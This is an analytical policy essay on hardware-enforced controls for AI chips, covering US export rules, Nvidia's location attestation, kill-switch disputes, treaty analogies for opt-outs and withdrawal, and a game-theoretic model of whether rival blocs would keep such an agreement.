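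A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the department published it. It requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center anywhere to have a license if they know the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies that could not buy such chips had been renting them abroad. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

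The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 11 weeks. The limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites.

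The rule covers chips that owners already have. If a data center in Malaysia starts serving Chinese companies above the limit years after it bought its chips, it needs a license, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

This lets one state change the rules for deployed hardware without new firmware. But the chips do not enforce the change, so compliance depends on the threat of losing future supplies. That threat is weaker against a company that already has all the chips it needs than against a cloud company that buys new ones every year.

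Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers "associated software and technology". If the department applied this to drivers or firmware, Nvidia might need a license to send a fix to a data center with Chinese customers. A flexHEG agreement would have to exempt signed updates from export controls, or one approver could stop the others' decisions from reaching the chips.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

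Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on sales to China. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor. APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don't have backdoors* dates the summons to the end of July 2025. The agency also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, which it believed could serve as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

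Nvidia replied within days in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it made users distrust the systems that contained it.

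The comparison with the Clipper Chip is fair for a secret switch under one government's control. It fits a flexHEG chip less well, because the owner would know about the mechanism and the approvers could publish its design. Nvidia's denial also leaves much of a foreign buyer's problem unsolved, because even if no Nvidia chip contains a kill switch, the company could add one in a later firmware update or stop supplying updates.

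Nvidia was also responding to American lawmakers. In May 2025 a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include technology that detects when someone has moved a chip abroad illegally. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the bill left room for further measures, including remote kill switches. Such a law would go further than export controls by regulating what makers build into a chip as well as where they can send it.

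Lawmakers were still pressing for tighter limits in late 2026. On 30 November, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that the annual defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer basis in statute.

### What Fleet Intelligence can do

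On the same day, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs to AI developers. The software lets neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the software had been largely optional until then.

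Nvidia's technical description explains how it works:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service.
3. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a key that Nvidia has certified.
4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.

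The service judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a server that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. A longer delay is weak evidence of distance, because a slow network can also cause it.

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Its agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings. An earlier Nvidia post says the software cannot modify a GPU's configuration or operation. Nvidia is releasing the agent's source code, so operators can check what it collects. The company could respond to a failed check by refusing further sales or support, but the chips would keep running.

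The software's coverage is also limited. Attestation works on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H20. The software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the world's frontier chips. A smuggler can leave the agent off a stolen server. Nvidia would then know its chips had stopped reporting but not where they were, which is one reason the company still sends people to inspect customers' sites.

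The fourth step would matter most for flexHEG chips, because Nvidia decides which firmware passes the check. If approvers signed a new version and Nvidia did not add it to the list of expected values, every chip that installed it would fail. The approvers would therefore need to publish their own list and run their own attestation service.

### The Senate hearing

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorized a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

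In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked why the government had allowed it. Senators from both parties therefore want more government control over the company.

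The US government also has informal influence. Huang was briefly out as Nvidia's chief executive, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials, IANS reports. The board said their input made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security. An approver in another country could reasonably doubt that a company in this position would refuse a request from the US government.

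### Locked harvesters in Chechnya

Farm machinery has been disabled remotely from another country. In 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer and sent some of them more than 1,000 kilometers to Chechnya. That May, CNN reported that the thieves could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed local contact, and the dealer, rather than Deere itself, may have sent the command.

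Few people would object to locking stolen harvesters, and a government that wants to stop chip smuggling can cite this case. But the same command would also lock the harvester of a lawful owner whose government has fallen out with the maker's. Farmers in a third country might reasonably wonder what would happen to their own harvest in a trade dispute.

### The arguments for and against unilateral control

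The home state's best argument is that a multilateral vote is badly suited to stopping smuggling. If China were one of five approvers and every approver had to sign, it could block any measure against smuggling into China. Even a friendly group might take months to agree. By contrast, the Commerce Department's remote-access rule took effect on publication, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. The department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a gap in limits that already applied to physical shipments.

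Smuggling is also widespread. Epoch AI traces roughly a third of China's computing power to it. This supports the case for better controls, but it also shows that years of unilateral control did not stop smuggling. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one option, a chip that works only within an agreed area. That would do more to prevent smuggling than another licensing rule.

Buyers reply that they cannot build a hospital system or a national research center on chips whose terms of use one foreign government can change overnight. Recent US policy gives them reason to worry. The government restricted the H20 and then allowed its sale. In January 2025 it published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later it said it would not enforce the system, and it formally withdrew it in November 2026. Buyers could not have planned for these reversals, though they may have welcomed some of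 them.

Buyers also argue that unreliable supply will drive them to other makers. In the short term they have few alternatives, because Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's. The argument is stronger over the longer period a flexHEG system would need, since new chips might not displace older ones in frontier development until the early 2030s. A state that expects to be cut off has time to build its own chip industry before then.

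Some controls could benefit both sides. Aarne and Petrie note that the United States has restricted chip sales to several countries mainly because it fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Honest buyers in those countries would gain from being able to prove where their chips are and how they use them. They would gain much less from a mechanism that let the United States switch the chips off.

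A sensible division of authority would let each home state refuse new sales and let the approvers control everything that changes how an installed chip behaves. The home state could still ask for stolen chips to be shut down, but only the approvers could do it, by withholding the licenses. The United States would probably object that this gives China a say over chips stolen for Chinese use. If any one approver's license were enough to keep a chip working, China could keep every smuggled chip running. Under the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc could instead disable much of the others' computing power by refusing licenses. The United States could then shut down smuggled chips without China's consent, but China could also shut down chips in American data centers.

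### Open designs and shared signing

The first remedy is to publish the guarantee processor's design, so that rivals can look for hidden keys and functions. Aarne and Petrie doubt that today's commercial security modules would be good enough. Makers rush their chips to market, few buyers can judge a chip's security, and the security functions are often so tightly integrated with the rest of the maker's design that a competitor could not copy them.

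They see more promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, the core of a secure operating system. These projects have limited funds, which governments could easily increase.

Publication might not reveal a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice, so that any unexplained choice would stand out. Joint design would take longer than adapting an existing product, and would still leave the accelerator's design, and any hidden functions in it, secret.

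Shared signing would block the method that A used in the example. Approvers would have to sign accelerator firmware as well as rulesets, and the guarantee processor would keep the accelerator from starting with firmware they hadn't signed. However, the review would delay updates. If reviewers needed two weeks for each file, a known security flaw would stay unpatched on every chip for two weeks.

The chip maker could be allowed to sign urgent repairs alone, with each lasting 30 days, but it could then also issue an "urgent" restriction every month. Signing rules also can't force a company to write code, so the approvers would need copies of the source code and the tools to compile it in order for another company to take over. Nvidia would be very unlikely to give these to a group that included China, because they would reveal much of how its chips work.

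### Two processors that must agree

If rival blocs cannot agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same backdoor. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude.

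Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that a second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. At that rate, it would add about $1,600 to a $31,000 H100, or $16 million to a cluster of 10,000, which a frontier developer could afford. The engineering cost is harder to estimate, because two independently designed processors would have to produce identical outputs at very high speed, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details open.

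However, the design gives each bloc a new kind of veto. If the device locks when the two processors' outputs differ, either bloc can stop every chip by making its own processor give a different answer. It could hide the command in its half of the design, where the other bloc might not find it. The second processor protects against a backdoor that allows forbidden work, but not against one that stops the chip from working. Either bloc could also block an update by failing to write its own version. Adding a third processor from a neutral country and requiring only two of the three outputs to match would remove both vetoes at a further cost, if the blocs could agree on a neutral country.

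A device must also compare the outputs, and both blocs must trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since the builder would want them to be hard to open. They reject having each bloc build its rival's guarantee processors, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

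### Watching the factory

Publishing a design does not help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each major bloc stay at the factory, that manufacturing equipment produce only the approved design unless an international official authorizes a change, and that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Officials would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct sabotaged devices to a particular customer.

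Inspectors would also take a small sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, and examine it thoroughly. If p is the share they sample and n is the number of compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Compromised devices | Chance of detection, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection, sampling 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
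| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good protection against a maker that alters enough chips for a secret training run, provided that inspectors can recognize an altered chip, but it is poor protection against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie say might take only one compromised device. If the examination destroyed every sampled chip, sampling one in 1,000 would cost about $31 million per million H100s, or 0.1% of their value. The political obstacles would be greater, because Taiwan's TSMC would have to admit inspectors from China and its other customers would worry about their own designs.

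### Local stocks of licenses

Buyers could also protect themselves by stockpiling operating licenses. If the issuer stopped sending new ones, the chips would keep running until the stockpile ran out. This costs almost nothing to set up, and a maker confident that it will behave well should have little objection.

The size of the stock determines who bears the risk. A buyer with 12 monthly licenses could keep operating through a year of political trouble, but it could also keep operating for a year after deciding to break the rules. In that year, 10,000 H100s at peak speed could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for about 60 training runs at the example threshold. A three-month stock would cut this to a quarter and still leave time to negotiate.

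A stock of licenses can also delay new rules. If each license names version 7 as the oldest permitted ruleset, chips can keep running version 7 after the approvers have signed version 8. The ruleset's expiry date would limit this delay, but it would also limit the buyer's protection. A buyer with a full stock of licenses would still depend on the maker to repair security flaws and replace broken chips.

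## Refusing a change, leaving the agreement and splitting the rules

A state that loses a vote on chip rules may want to refuse that one change, leave the agreement, or join other dissatisfied states in running a different ruleset. Ordinary treaties leave all three options open because each government controls its own ships and reactors. When chips enforce the rules, these options exist only if the designers provide for them, because the chips keep checking for the same approvers' signatures whatever a government announces.

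Suppose there are five approvers, A to E. A new ruleset needs four signatures, an extension of the old one needs three, and each ruleset lasts 90 days. A, B, C and D sign a file that cuts the threshold in the example rule from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and E objects.

| What E does | What E wants | What happens to its installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the change | The old threshold, and continued membership | They keep the old threshold for up to 90 days, then lock unless two other approvers help E extend it |
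| Leaves the agreement | Freedom from all the rules | The same |
| Splits off with one other approver | A separate ruleset for the two of them | The same, because two signatures are too few for a new ruleset or an extension |

### Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium

The 1946 whaling convention lets members opt out of a single rule. Its International Whaling Commission can change catch limits, hunting seasons and the list of protected species by three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), sets out what happens next:

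1. The Commission notifies every government, and the change takes effect after 90 days if nobody objects.
2. If any government objects in time, the change waits another 90 days for everyone.
3. Other governments can object during the extra 90 days, or within 30 days of the last objection made in that period, whichever ends later.
4. The change then binds every government that has not objected. An objector stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

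A United Nations record shows how the procedure worked in 1971. The Commission notified governments of several changes on 6 July, and the changes that no government opposed took effect on 5 October. Japan and the Soviet Union objected to one change, which took effect for everyone else on 3 January 1972. The extra time after an objection protects a government that would accept a limit only if its competitors did, but it can also lead more governments to object.

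In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and the moratorium took effect for the other members on 3 February 1983, according to the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). Peru withdrew its objection that July. Japan did the same in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway and Russia have kept their objections.

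Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the International Whaling Commission complained that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier resolutions calling on it to stop. Norwegian whalers killed 418 minke whales in the 2026 season, about a quarter of the 1,641 their government allowed, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). The resolutions did not change Norway's behaviour, whereas Japan gave way after a threat to its fishing industry.

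The whaling moratorium has survived Norway's exemption because a catch of a few hundred whales a year does not cancel the benefit of other countries' restraint. A limit on AI training might not survive one exemption, since the exempt state could build the model that all the others had agreed not to build. Opt-outs are therefore better suited to rules whose benefits grow with each state that complies, such as security standards for data centers, than to outright bans.

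An objection also covers only the rule it was made against. Norway had to object separately when the Commission classified a stock of minke whales in the northeastern Atlantic as protected. If E opted out of the lower threshold, the other approvers could still make the safety test so hard that few large models passed it, and E would have to object again.

### Opting out on a chip

Norway needed no help from other members to keep whaling, but E would need signatures to keep its old threshold. The approvers could promise in the treaty to sign two versions of every disputed ruleset, with the old threshold in the version for E's chips. E would then rely on the governments that had just outvoted it to keep that promise. E would be safer if chips carrying its label accepted an extension signed by E alone.

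With a label like this, a developer in A's territory could rent E's chips over the internet and train at the old limit, so the exemption would have to cover E's developers as well as its hardware. Members would also want attestations from all of E's chips, because E could otherwise relabel machines it had bought elsewhere.

E would also miss security repairs if they arrived in the same file as the rule it rejected. Approvers would have to issue repairs separately and keep testing them on the old ruleset. If E rejected one change and D rejected another, engineers might have to support four combinations of rules. Ten independent opt-outs could produce 1,024 combinations. Limiting each exemption to a fixed period, perhaps two years, would keep the number manageable.

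### Japan leaves and Iceland returns

Under Article XI of the whaling convention, a government that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June that year. Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018, six days before the deadline. It kept its vote until it left on 30 June 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Japan’s decision to quit the International Whaling Commission is officially confirmed* (2019).

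Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, although it had committed to doing so by 1990. The complaint has some merit, because the moratorium's text includes that commitment. But the text required the Commission only to consider other catch limits, not to adopt them.

Japan had continued to hunt whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention exempts from its limits. When it left the convention, it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters but stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so withdrawal did not simply free it to hunt more.

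Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in time, and it left the convention in June 1992. It rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland still permits whaling. The South China Morning Post's *Iceland resumes whale hunt amid protest* (2026) lists Iceland, Japan and Norway as the only countries that openly permit it. Each used a different legal route. A chip agreement with opt-outs would need a rule to stop members from leaving and rejoining to claim an exemption after the deadline for objections.

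Norway kept its objection and stayed a member, while Japan gave up its objection under pressure and left three decades later. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that a right to refuse one rule can keep a state in an agreement it would otherwise leave. However, the rule may then never bind the states it was mainly meant for.

Article XI also lets other governments leave on the same day as the first departing state if they give notice within a month of receiving a copy of its notice. In a chip agreement, the same rule would reassure a state afraid of staying bound after its rival had left, but it could also cause the whole agreement to collapse after one departure.

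### Article X and North Korea

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection because it suspected the country had produced undeclared plutonium. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, then suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

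On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that only one day of its original notice period remained. A new notice would have run until 10 April. The argument was weak, because accepting it would let a government suspend a notice, keep it in reserve for years and then leave overnight. The treaty's members have never formally settled North Korea's status.

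By then North Korea had expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that sanctions did not stop the weapons program.

The notice period was supposed to give other governments time to respond before the restrictions ended. North Korea could ignore it because it controlled the reactor, the fuel and the staff. Chips with a trustworthy clock could enforce a notice period even if a state wanted to skip it. They could also keep enforcing the rules long after the state had the legal right to leave.

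### What a departing state must give up

The terms of withdrawal vary widely:

| Agreement | Notice | Reason required | What happens to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | By 1 January, to leave on 30 June | None | The state keeps it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events | The treaty sets no rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events | The convention sets no rule |
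| Outer Space Treaty | One year | None | The state keeps it |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events | The state surrenders or disables its larger chip clusters |

Article XV of Scher and colleagues' draft borrows its wording on extraordinary events from older treaties but is much stricter with a state that leaves. During the 12 months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Members can still take "Protective Actions" against it afterward, including cyberattacks and military strikes, if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

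A state that left the treaty would therefore still be subject to the ban. This follows from the draft's premise that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that doubted this premise would be giving up much of its computing industry for the right to withdraw, and might prefer never to join.

Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers that their draft does not use. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or every new chip could need continuing approval from several states. Members could put important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew. This last option needs no new chip technology, but it would give the host countries a great deal of power over both sides.

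### Why the legal right can be hollow

Suppose E gives notice, waits 12 months and legally leaves. Its chips still hold the original list of approvers and require four signatures for a new ruleset, of which E can provide only one. The current rules expire within 90 days, and E's data centers then stop unless at least two former partners help it extend the rules. If E owned 100,000 H100s at $31,000 each, it would depend on governments it no longer had a treaty with to keep using $3.1 billion of hardware.

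E's government could not suspend the rules the way Iran suspended the IAEA's Code 3.1. It could refuse to install new rules, but the old ones would still expire, and opening the enclosures might destroy the chips.

A government that foresees this will treat joining as permanent, even if the agreement allows withdrawal. It might then demand a veto, buy fewer protected chips, or keep a reserve of unprotected ones. A workable way to leave could make states more willing to join, but it would also weaken the assurance that a rule will hold.

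Delayed release is one way to balance the two. Each chip would carry its owner's national label and a rule for transferring control:

1. E signs a notice of withdrawal, and a depositary countersigns it to confirm that the other members have seen it.
2. E loads the notice onto its chips, which keep the existing ruleset for 12 months even if nobody signs an extension.
3. After 12 months, the chips stop recognizing the other approvers and accept rulesets signed by E alone.

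The countersignature stops E from preparing a secret data center for release while pretending to stay. However, a depositary under pressure from A could refuse to sign. If the chips accepted a countersignature from any one of three depositaries in different countries, E would be trapped only if all three refused, but a single corrupt depositary could help E leave in secret.

The second step is just as important, because without it the other approvers could punish E during the notice period by letting its chips lock. But it also means that E's chips would run under fixed rules for a year and could not receive tighter ones in an emergency.

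Under delayed release, an enforced ruleset is only ever guaranteed for the next year. That may be long enough for rivals to prepare, but AI can advance a lot in a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient in that time, E's released chips could do work that would have needed three times as many chips when E gave notice. Approvers who want Scher and colleagues' kind of ban would reject delayed release because it ends with a large stock of unrestricted chips.

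Alternatively, E's chips could revert to the baseline ruleset, which would make leaving survivable for most countries but not for a leading AI developer.

### Commitments that lapse

When a binding commitment lapses, the chips return to their owner's control instead of locking. A state can therefore leave without anyone's consent by not renewing.

A single expiry date would make renewal dangerous. Suppose every member locks all its chips for a year from 1 January. If E quietly declines to renew when the year ends and the others renew, E is free for a year while its rivals stay locked. Staggering the expiry dates reduces E's advantage. The table assumes that each member locks a quarter of its chips at a time, that E stops renewing on 1 January, and that the others stop renewing as soon as they notice.

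| Date | Share of E's chips that is free | Share of each other member's chips that is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 25% | 0% |
| 1 April | 50% | 25% |
| 1 July | 75% | 50% |
| 1 October | 100% | 75% |
| Next 1 January | 100% | 100% |

E stays ahead by a quarter of its stock for a year. Members could remove even that lead by making chips accept a renewal only after all five members have signed one. If E did not sign, the first quarter of every member's chips would come free on the same day.

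Conditional renewals would let any member end the agreement by doing nothing. A refusal to sign would free everyone's chips from the rules, rather than shut them down as it would under an ordinary expiring ruleset. A state that believed it would win an unrestricted race could bargain by threatening to refuse, so this design is safest when no member believes it would win.

### Making chips outside the agreement

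A state that could not release its old chips might gradually replace them with unprotected chips it made itself. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately distributing the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. Today's industry is already distributed this way, since no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

Members cannot count on chip production staying divided among countries. The harder it is for a state to free its existing chips from a ruleset, the stronger its reason to fund an independent chip industry. It could prepare to leave by building factories for permitted products, such as phone processors, and converting them later. Keeping production divided would also give the supplying countries power over everyone else, including the power to stop a member from leaving when it has good reason to.

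### When the approvers split

In a split, two or more groups each claim to be the agreement's legitimate authority. Chips have no way to verify these claims, so the outcome depends on how many keys each group holds. In the table, as before, a new ruleset needs four of five signatures and an extension needs three.

| How the approvers divide | Who can write new rules | Who can extend the old ones |
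|---|---|---|
| Four and one | The four | The four |
| Three and two | Nobody | The three |
| Two, two and one | Nobody | Nobody, so every chip locks |

Four of the five approving states can together remove the fifth's key, rewrite the rules and refuse to renew the fifth's licenses. If the states split three to two, the three can keep the old rules in force but cannot change them. If license extensions can be limited to specific chips, the three could renew the licenses for their own chips and let the other two states' chips lock.

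Two groups could each approve a different new ruleset only if some approvers signed both or too few signatures were required. If k of n approvers must sign, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members. When four of five must sign, at least three approvers would have to sign both rulesets. When three of six must sign, two groups with no members in common could issue conflicting rules to the same chips, and each would then race to give its ruleset the higher version number. The required number should therefore always be more than half of n.

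If the rules were split, access to models would be split too. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved flexHEG devices can run it. A leading state could use this to let another state run a model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. They describe such access as irrevocable.

After a split, A's chips might release new models only to devices that attest to version 8, in which case E's chips on version 7 would receive none. E could keep using the models it already had, but only until its own ruleset expired, which could happen within 90 days. A state relying on controlled deployment should insist that models already delivered keep running under the baseline ruleset.

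### Ethereum's split in 2016

Users of Ethereum, a platform built on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers copy and check), had much more freedom when they disagreed about its rules. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and diverted about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million.

Most of the community wanted to reverse the theft. On 20 July 2016 they switched to software that moved the money into an account from which investors could recover it. Others thought changing the ledger broke the principle that code is law, so they kept running the old software. Their version became Ethereum Classic, and both versions are still running.

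Neither side needed the other's permission. Anyone could download either program and run it on an ordinary computer, and both sides could copy the ledger's whole history at almost no cost. People who owned ether before the split had the same balance on both versions. Most of the money and developers went to the new version, which left the minority at a disadvantage, but nobody could shut down the minority's machines.

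Chip owners would lack this freedom. An owner could easily copy a ruleset, but not 100,000 accelerators. Even if an owner published better rules and most other owners agreed, the chips would reject the new rules, and the old ones would still expire.

The restriction is deliberate, because if owners could choose between rulesets as Ethereum's users did, every developer who disliked the 10^25 limit would choose one without it. Designers could instead use delayed release to give states the power to split the rules. The world would then not depend on a single quorum, though citizens and companies would still depend on their governments.

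### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U(W), while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first bloc to break the agreement wins if no catastrophe occurs.

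Breaking the agreement is worth the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. Cooperation is stable when that is less than 1:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

They take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U(W) because, in their view, states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They take 0.1 for P(doom), partly from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. With these values, the condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so cooperation is stable if the first to cheat has a less than 74 percent chance of winning.

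| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Cooperation is stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.36 |

For cooperation to be stable whatever P(W|D) is, P(doom) must exceed 1 − 1/U(W), but the appendix gives this threshold, one of its two, as 1/U(W). The correct value comes from the hardest case, in which a cheater is certain to win and P(W|D) is 1. Cooperation is then stable only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, and solving for P(doom) gives 1 − 1/U(W).

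The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, the appendix's threshold is a 67 percent chance of catastrophe, when 33 percent would be enough. When U(W) is above 2, the mistake is more serious because it makes an unstable agreement look safe. If winning is worth 4, the appendix's threshold is 25 percent and the correct one is 75 percent. At a 30 percent risk, a cheater certain to win would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, far more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. The error does not affect the figure of 0.74.

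The model also probably understates how attractive cheating is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0 and the other values stay the same, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

A bloc that is far ahead may not join. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the value of cooperating, which is 1. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if its rival offered concessions that raised the value of cooperating by more than 8 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions of this kind.

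Even a stable agreement can fail if one side fears that the other will leave. The two sides are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which both do best by cooperating but each wants to leave if it expects the other to. Evidence of one secret data center would raise suspicions that there were more. Aarne and Petrie think trust could recover if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections and had not gained too large a lead.

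### Secret circumvention and sudden collapse

The model helps explain why Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable than an enforced ruleset. A bloc that secretly frees its own chips from the rules has a better chance of winning if its rival's chips stay bound by them and the bloc can veto any change to those rules.

Suppose the first to cheat has a 0.6 chance of winning under verification and 0.9 under enforcement. With Aarne and Petrie's other values, cheating is worth 0.81 under verification and 1.22 under enforcement, so the same governments would keep a verification agreement but break an enforcement one. These probabilities are only illustrative, but it is plausible that the first to cheat would have a better chance under enforcement when two blocs must both sign every change.

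The argument is weaker if four of five signatures are enough, because the four honest approvers could then loosen their own chips' rules within days of discovering the cheating. The cheater would need an ally to stop them. Delayed release would help much less, because a victim could lose the race during a 12-month wait. A shorter wait after inspectors confirmed a violation would be sensible, though the cheater would try to keep the inspectors out.

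How quickly a cheater gains computing power depends on the method. Opening enclosures one at a time is slow, but a flaw in the firmware could free very large numbers of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a flaw might deter states from accepting an enforced ruleset.

The counterargument is that an agreement based on verification can collapse suddenly. Its members own many chips that can do forbidden work at any time, so once one side breaks the agreement, both can switch to dangerous methods the same day. Enforced rules would still stop most of those chips from doing forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie add that the fear of such a collapse might discourage cheating. If a collapse raised P(doom) from 0.1 to 0.3, the stability limit would rise from 0.74 to 0.95.

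Enforcement would also be more stable than verification alone if a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded. With near-real-time verification, the violator might have only hours to gain that advantage, and Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible in April 2025 that this would be enough. Training could be fast enough, since a million H100s at peak speed could perform 10^25 operations in about 83 minutes. But turning the resulting model into military or economic dominance would presumably take much longer, and the rival would be training too.

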